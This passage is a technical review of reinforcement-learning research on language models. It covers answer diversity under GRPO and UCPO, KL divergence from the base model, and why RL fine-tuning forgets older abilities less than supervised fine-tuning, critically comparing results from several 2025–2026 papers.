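Pass@k at large k also gives credit for lucky guesses. A model that guesses the right answer to a problem on 2% of attempts has a pass@256 of 99.4% on it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore distinguishes correct answers from correct reasoning, and notes that the usual reward depends only on the answer. If training replaced lucky guesses with sound reasoning on some problems, pass@256 could fall on others without any loss of real ability.

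This matters for whether reinforcement learning improves reasoning, but it does not support the KL-minimal claim, because the filtered model keeps lucky and sound derivations in the same ratio as the base model. Training that favored sound derivations would produce a better model, but it would also move the model further from the base model than the reward required.

Formatting creates a similar ambiguity. Chen and colleagues accept a response if any of its boxed answers is right, and find that this rule raises the base model's scores on every test set. Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning under a stricter rule is therefore better presentation of answers the base model could already reach.

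### Training towards an even spread

Lochab and colleagues blame the loss of diversity on the objective's indifference between correct answers, combined with random sampling, which turns small leads into large ones. Their remedy, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), gives the objective a preference. For a policy π with success rate J, it maximises

log J − τ · KL(u‖π(· | S))

where u gives every correct response the same probability and τ sets the strength of the preference. For any τ above zero, the only optimum is a policy that always succeeds and spreads its probability evenly over the correct set.

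In practice, UCPO changes only how GRPO divides its positive updates among the correct responses in a group. It splits a fraction 1 − τ of the update weight equally among them and the remaining τ in proportion to the inverse of each response's probability. Lochab and colleagues set τ to 0.2. If a group then contains four correct responses and one is far less likely than the rest, that response gets about 40% of the weight and the others get about 20% each.

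The probabilities of whole responses usually differ greatly, because each is a product over hundreds of tokens. As written, the UCPO formula therefore gives a bonus mostly to the least likely correct response in the group, which will often be the longest. This counteracts the advantage of common responses, but it doesn't spread probability evenly over solution methods.

They trained three models on 10,000 competition problems and compared UCPO with GRPO and five other methods. The scores below are averages over five test sets, with 64 responses sampled per problem at a temperature of 1.

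| Model | GRPO pass@1 (%) | UCPO pass@1 (%) | GRPO pass@64 (%) | UCPO pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

UCPO had the highest average pass@64 for all three models, and only the smallest model lost much in pass@1. But the averages count each test set equally, and two of the five, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, have only 30 problems each. With Qwen2.5-7B, UCPO solved six more AIME problems than GRPO, which accounts for 4.0 of the 4.8 points it gained over GRPO in average pass@64.

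Lochab and colleagues also measured variety among correct responses directly, as the share of mathematical expressions in a correct response that do not appear in the other correct responses to the same problem. This share averaged 0.215 for UCPO and 0.182 for GRPO, and the difference was largest on AIME (0.218 for UCPO and 0.150 for GRPO). The measure can detect a loss of variety that pass@k misses, but it also depends on the number of correct responses, because a response has fewer chances to share an expression when there are few others.

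Neither comparison includes the models before this training, so the results show that GRPO produces less variety than UCPO, but not how much of the base model's variety GRPO loses. If the base models also scored about 0.18, GRPO would have kept their level of variety and UCPO would have increased it. An even spread is also not the closest policy, so a method that gets nearer to an even spread may be moving away from the base model.

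### Measuring the proportions directly

A direct test would compare the probabilities that the base and trained models give to the same correct responses. If training raises the success rate on a prompt from s to μ along the KL-minimal path, it multiplies the probability of every correct response by μ/s, so log(π(y)/π0(y)) should equal log(μ/s) for all of them. Any spread in these log ratios means that training has changed the relative probabilities of the correct responses.

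The average change also has a simple estimate. By the chain rule for KL divergence,

KL(π(· | S)‖π0(· | S)) = E[ log(π(y)/π0(y)) ] − log(μ/s)

where the average is over correct responses from the trained model. Researchers can estimate it by sampling from the trained model, keeping the correct responses and scoring each one under both models. They also need accurate success rates, which requires many samples on hard prompts. They don't have to list the correct set. Shenfeld and colleagues, Chen and colleagues and Lochab and colleagues do not report this quantity for their language models.

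Matching the closest policy over whole responses is very demanding. If the success rate rises from 30% to 90%, the closest policy makes each correct response exactly three times as likely, a log ratio of 1.1 nats. For a response of 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.001 nats per token. If training changed the wording or layout enough to raise the average to 0.01 nats per token, the total would be 10 nats, about nine more than necessary. A trained language model could easily be this far from the closest policy and still choose between solution methods as the base model did.

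It therefore also helps to sort the correct responses by method and compare how often each model uses each one. Grouping responses cannot raise the KL divergence, so a large divergence between the models' method frequencies cannot come from wording alone. The experiment by Li and colleagues with five styles of database query comes close to this test. The model shifted to a single style, which is a large change in proportions, but the experiment used an artificial base model and one kind of task.

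According to Lochab and colleagues, *LAD* (Wendi Li and Sharon Li, 2026) states that maximising expected advantage distorts the relative proportions of correct responses, and replaces that objective with one that preserves the previous policy's proportions. If every update preserved them exactly, the trained model would keep the base model's proportions. With approximate updates, they could still drift, as they can in EM with inexact M-steps.

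## Does closeness to the base model explain why reinforcement learning forgets less?

Reinforcement learning usually damages a model's older abilities less than SFT does, and usually ends closer to the base model. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that this closeness explains why it forgets less. Their experiments fit this explanation, but other groups have trained some models that forgot little despite moving far from the base model, and others that forgot a lot despite moving less.

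### The forgetting experiments

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, common misconceptions, instruction following and programming. In a simulated robot experiment, they trained OpenVLA-7B to pick up a can and measured forgetting on its older ability to open and close drawers.

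A method can forget little because it has learned little. To account for this, the researchers trained dozens of models with different hyperparameters and compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on the old ones. The settings they list allow up to 80 combinations for SFT and 10 for reinforcement learning, so the search probably gave SFT a better chance of finding a good trade-off.

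Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new tasks with almost no change on the old benchmarks. In mathematics, SFT lost a lot of older ability for even small gains. In chemistry and tool use, it lost little at first, but the losses grew quickly as it approached high accuracy on the new task. In chemistry runs with larger models, of 7 and 14 billion parameters, SFT started from higher scores on the old benchmarks but faced the same trade-off. The reinforcement-learning runs were not repeated at those sizes.

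### Which measure of change predicts forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. They did most of this work on ParityMNIST, where the new task was to name a digit with the right parity and the older ability was recognising clothing. A quadratic curve in KL(base‖trained), measured on the digit images, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting between models (R² = 0.96). SFT runs with different labels reached different trade-offs between the two tasks, but they and the reinforcement learning runs all fell on this curve. Other measures of how much the model had changed predicted forgetting less well.

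| Measure of change | R² of a quadratic fit |
|---|---|
| KL(base‖trained) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(trained‖base) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Change in hidden activations, L2 | 0.55 |
| Change in hidden activations, L1 | 0.52 |
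| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |

These results are evidence against explanations based on how far the weights or activations move. However, the Fisher-weighted measure's low score is surprising. It uses inputs from the older task, and for small changes such a measure approximates the KL divergence on that task, which should be more relevant to forgetting than the divergence on the new task. The changes in these runs may have been too large for the approximation to hold.

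Another candidate explanation was that reinforcement learning changes only a few weights, as Mukherjee and colleagues argued in 2025. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this sparsity to bfloat16, a low-precision number format. In bfloat16, a weight of 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006, so an update of 0.00001 leaves it unchanged. When they trained in the more precise float32, the sparsity disappeared and the models performed identically.

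For the language models, the quadratic fit had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy, and point out that the residuals average zero. But the residuals of a least-squares quadratic average zero whatever their cause, so this doesn't support noise over other explanations. We should also expect some correlation between KL and forgetting, because every run starts with both at zero and more aggressive training tends to increase both. The fact that different methods share a curve is stronger evidence than the correlation alone.

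The convergence theorem concerns KL(trained‖base), but the best predictor of forgetting is KL(base‖trained). The two predicted forgetting almost equally well on ParityMNIST, but a policy that almost stops giving some correct answers can have a small KL(trained‖base) and a large KL(base‖trained). Forgetting also has an upper limit and KL(base‖trained) does not, so the fitted curve can only describe a limited range.

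### From new prompts to old ones

Forgetting is a change in behaviour on old prompts, but the divergence used to predict it is measured only on prompts from the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain the mechanism by which a large divergence on the new task would disrupt older abilities.

A divergence on the old prompts does limit forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove that the average reward on an old task changes by at most

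B · √(K/2)

Here K is KL(before‖after), the divergence between the model's responses to old-task prompts before and after the new training, and B is the range of the rewards. If the reward is 1 or 0, a K of 0.02 nats limits the loss of accuracy to 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing. A 200-token response reaches 2 nats at an average of only 0.01 nats per token.

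No such bound exists for a divergence on the new prompts. For a small parameter change Δ, the KL divergence on a set of prompts is approximately ½ ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher matrix for those prompts. New and old prompts have different Fisher matrices. Suppose a model has two parameters. The new task depends equally on both, with F equal to the identity matrix, while the old task depends only on the first. Moving either parameter by 0.1 produces a divergence of 0.005 nats on the new task. Moving the first parameter produces the same divergence on the old task, but moving the second produces none there. Two runs can therefore be equally close to the base model on the new task and forget different amounts of the old task.

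The divergence on new prompts can still predict forgetting well if the runs change the parameters in similar directions. This is more likely in ParityMNIST because every run trains on digits and starts from the same small network, which uses the same hidden layers for digits and clothing. Shenfeld and colleagues found that individual training steps with a larger KL change on digits tended to point more in the direction that increases errors on clothing. This shows that the interference occurs in individual steps, but it doesn't explain why larger KL changes go with more interference or show whether they would in a large language model.

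### Tests in other settings

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) compared forgetting with KL(base‖trained) on three new tasks: instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a number puzzle. The SFT runs used correct responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The self-SFT runs used correct responses that the model being trained had generated before training. Each table cell gives the KL divergence, then the average loss of accuracy on other tasks in percentage points.

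| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

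GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in every row, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. But in four of the six rows, the SFT method with the larger divergence forgot less than the other SFT method. The correlation between KL and forgetting over all the runs was 0.52. Pooling the tasks makes this correlation a harsh test, because divergences are much larger on Countdown than on the other tasks. Pooling doesn't affect the four reversals, though, because each occurs within a single task and model.

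Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, found an even weaker relation when they fine-tuned models on news-style and biomedical documents. For two models and two sets of documents, they compared the divergence on the documents with the loss of instruction-following and mathematical ability. The eight correlations ranged from −0.55 to +0.54, and three were negative. Each correlation is based on only six trained models, so none is distinguishable from zero. Even so, this scatter would be surprising if KL predicted forgetting as well here as it did for Shenfeld and colleagues.

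A single divergence also doesn't indicate which abilities a model will lose. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning mostly damaged abilities that the model had gained after pretraining. Across tasks, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was at least 0.83 for three models and 0.56 for the fourth. Some scores rose as the model moved away from its starting point. On a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Qwen3-8B's score had fallen from 57% after pretraining to 47% after post-training, and fine-tuning on news raised it to 54%.

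*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compares models trained on Countdown with GRPO and with evolution strategies. Both methods learn from a reward, but evolution strategies perturb the weights at random and move them towards the perturbations that score best. Under evolution strategies, accuracy on an older common-sense benchmark fell as the KL divergence grew. Under GRPO, that accuracy stayed stable over a wider range of divergences. Evolution strategies also score responses from slightly altered copies of the current model, so learning from a model's own responses does not seem to be enough to prevent forgetting. Random perturbations may change weights that matter for old tasks but have little effect on the new one, as in the two-parameter example.

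Models trained with policy-gradient methods can also forget substantially. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that takes images and text, on five visual reasoning tasks in turn. They chose datasets from 2025 because the model was less likely to have seen similar data in pretraining, and such exposure could hide forgetting. With GRPO, average accuracy fell from 59.3%, measured just after training on each task, to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With SFT, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. On a navigation task, the GRPO-trained model's final accuracy was 15%, below its 21% before fine-tuning.

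The average score on visual benchmarks outside the five tasks also fell, from 59.5% to 53.1% after GRPO and to 44.9% after SFT. Reinforcement learning still forgot less than SFT, but it forgot too much for Shenfeld and colleagues' phrase "minimal forgetting" to apply. The rewards were not purely binary, since the navigation task gave credit for each correct step and very short answers were penalized.

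Luo and colleagues attribute the forgetting partly to the usual KL penalty, which constrains behaviour only on the current task's prompts. On the 4-billion-parameter model, adding this penalty to GRPO raised the final average to 52.2%, but the gains were inconsistent across model sizes. They also write that Shenfeld and colleagues credit the penalty with part of reinforcement learning's robustness, which is mistaken because the language-model runs in *RL's Razor* had no penalty.

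### Is on-policy data the cause?

Self-SFT is a single round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a comparison that Shenfeld and colleagues didn't run. Its target is the filtered model, which is the fully successful policy closest to the base model. But in the runs by Chen, Razin and colleagues, Self-SFT moved the model 7 to 26 times as far from the base model as GRPO did, measured by KL(base‖trained). Choosing the closest policy as a target therefore doesn't ensure that training ends near that policy.

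One likely reason is that self-SFT used at most five stored responses per prompt. The policy that best fits those responses produces only them, so the gradient keeps pushing the model towards them even after it can solve the prompt. With fresh samples, the expected policy gradient falls to zero as the model approaches full success. The GRPO runs in the table also had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05, which may partly explain why they stayed close to the base model.

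Chen, Razin and colleagues tested how recent the training samples need to be. In their iterative SFT, the model generates new responses at the start of each epoch and trains on the correct ones. On IFEval and MMLU, two Qwen models trained this way matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. SFT on responses saved from a GRPO run also forgot little, although it gained slightly less than GRPO itself. Approximately on-policy responses therefore give much of the benefit with less computation. These results do not establish that closeness to the base model explains the reduced forgetting, since the paper reports no divergences for these runs.

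Lai and colleagues, who also reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning forgets less, attribute this to how it weights responses. In their reply, Shenfeld and colleagues take this to mean that learning from wrong responses reduces forgetting. Their counterexample is 1–0 Reinforce, which ignores wrong responses but behaved like GRPO. Chen, Razin and colleagues, in their own reply, instead take the explanation to be implicit regularisation from a particular advantage estimator, so they compared GRPO with REINFORCE, which in their version uses no advantage estimate. Each cell below gives the gain on the new task, then the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points.

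| Model and new task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2; 27.8 | 17.8; 7.7 | 18.4; 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1; 38.5 | 8.6; −0.1 | 14.6; −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5; 36.4 | 7.5; −0.8 | 60.4; −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2; 5.6 | 5.7; 2.9 | 17.0; 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4; 14.6 | 6.4; −0.6 | 8.4; 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4; 29.2 | 11.9; −0.1 | 29.2; −0.3 |

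The last row is the most informative, because REINFORCE gained slightly more than SFT and forgot nothing, while SFT lost 29 points. In some other rows, REINFORCE learned much less than SFT, so its low forgetting there is weaker evidence. On IFEval, REINFORCE forgot more than GRPO on both models without gaining more. The advantage estimate may therefore reduce forgetting on some tasks, but on-policy data seems to account for most of the difference from SFT. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for the Llama models on IFEval.

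### The two-peak models

Chen, Razin and colleagues explain the benefit of on-policy data by the order of the arguments in the KL divergence. SFT minimises KL(target‖trained), while penalised reinforcement learning minimises KL(trained‖target). Minimising the second can make the trained policy miss some of the target's peaks, so one might expect reinforcement learning to forget more.

They simulated both orders with bell-shaped distributions on a line. The ideal policy has an old peak with 75% of the probability, which represents existing abilities, and a new peak with the other 25%. They measured forgetting as the loss of overlap with the old peak once the policy had reached an overlap of 0.9 with the new one. When the policy had only one peak, it had to leave the old position to reach the new one. SFT lost 0.64 of the old overlap and the reinforcement-learning version lost 0.70. When the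 policy began with two peaks, one of them near the old position, SFT lost 0.12, while the reinforcement-learning version moved the second peak into place and left the first almost unchanged. But the reinforcement-learning version also began to forget when the second peak started further from its destination.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) formalises this picture and proves theorems about it. Let p_old and p_new be the two peaks, and let the trained policy be β · p_old + (1 − β) · p_new, where only the share β can change. SFT on new data minimises KL(p_new‖policy). If the peaks do not overlap, this equals −log(1 − β), which is smallest at β = 0. SFT therefore removes the old peak completely, even though the policy could represent it perfectly.

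Reinforcement learning is modelled as minimising KL(policy‖target), where the old peak has a share α of the target and β of the policy. The minimum is at β = α, so the policy keeps the old peak. If the policy's old peak can also move, the gradient that moves it shrinks roughly as exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the old and new peaks in standard deviations. This factor is 0.14 at a distance of 4 and 0.0003 at a distance of 8.

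The comparison gives the two methods different targets, because reinforcement learning's target includes the old peak and the SFT data does not. If a share α of the SFT data were old responses, SFT would also end at β = α, as Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove in their analysis of replay (mixing old data into the new training set). *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) makes a similar objection to a comparison of this kind, that the result depends on the target distributions as well as the objectives. The simulation by Chen, Razin and colleagues appears to have the same difference in targets.

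A binary reward without a penalty doesn't provide such a target. Suppose responses from the new peak earn 1, those from the old peak earn 0, and a single logit sets the old peak's share, β. Plain policy gradient changes this logit at a rate of −β(1 − β). SFT on new responses changes it at a rate of about −β when the peaks barely overlap. Both methods drive the old share to zero, at nearly the same rate once it is small. The theory therefore doesn't explain why reinforcement learning without a penalty forgot little in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. It also leaves out prompts, although a language model can stop giving an old kind of response to new prompts and still give it to old ones.

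The theory identifies a practical risk for on-policy methods. If the old peak has a share of 1%, a batch of 64 responses has a 53% chance of containing none from it. In that case, the update is computed as if only the new peak existed. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan call this starvation. Replacing 5% of the samples with old responses reduces the chance to 2%. Reweighting the samples keeps the expected gradient the same, and no weight exceeds 1.05, so the correction adds little variance.

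### Methods based on these ideas

On-policy distillation applies the same idea without a reward. The student generates a response, and a teacher provides target probabilities for the tokens in that response. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a 2026 method from Shenfeld and others, the teacher is the same model with a demonstration added to its prompt. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* reports that SDFT reduces forgetting while the model learns new skills. In the two-peak theory, SDFT keeps the old peak as long as the demonstration has some influence on the teacher, because the teacher's distribution still contains that peak.

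Padmanabhan and colleagues use self-distillation to teach a model facts from documents. Their method, Distillation via Split Contexts (DiSC), gives a frozen copy of the model the preceding text and computes its probabilities for the next sentence. It then trains the model to match those probabilities without the preceding text. The table shows results for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct after training on 5,000 invented news passages. "Cautious SFT" uses the learning rate that taught the most while limiting the loss on each older ability to about five points. The DiSC run uses a learning rate chosen by the same rule.

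| Method | New facts (%) | Instruction following (%) | Mathematics (%) | Programming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| SFT | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| SFT on the model's own paraphrases | 42.9 | 63.9 | 28.3 | 71.3 |
| Cautious SFT | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| DiSC | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

DiSC learned the most and forgot much less than ordinary SFT, even though its training text came from the documents and not from the model. A nearby target can therefore reduce forgetting without on-policy samples. The paraphrases did come from the model, but it wrote them with the original document in its context, so the new facts in them were presumably still improbable without the document. Cautious SFT also preserved most older abilities, which suggests that a lower learning rate accounts for much of the retention and that DiSC's advantage is mainly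 that it learned more.

Luo and colleagues' method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), tries to limit how much the policy changes on old prompts without storing them. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most and penalises further changes to them during later tasks. On the five visual tasks, CPO's average accuracy was 69.7% just after training on each task and 67.3% after all five. The best of the other reinforcement-learning methods, GSPO, fell from 70.1% to 55.9%. When they marked the same number of weights at random, the final average was only 56.2%, so the choice of weights matters. The KL divergence on prompts from earlier tasks, which is the quantity in their bound, was also much smaller for CPO than for GSPO.

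Similar measures can reduce forgetting in SFT. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combines a weak KL penalty with replay of text that approximates the model's earlier training data. In fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's weights, models trained this way learned the new task as well as those given standard fine-tuning, and forgetting fell more than sevenfold on average. A KL penalty without replay was less reliable for Padmanabhan and colleagues. On the news passages, it raised the Qwen model's instruction-following score only from 65.8% to 69.8%, about 11 points below its level before training.
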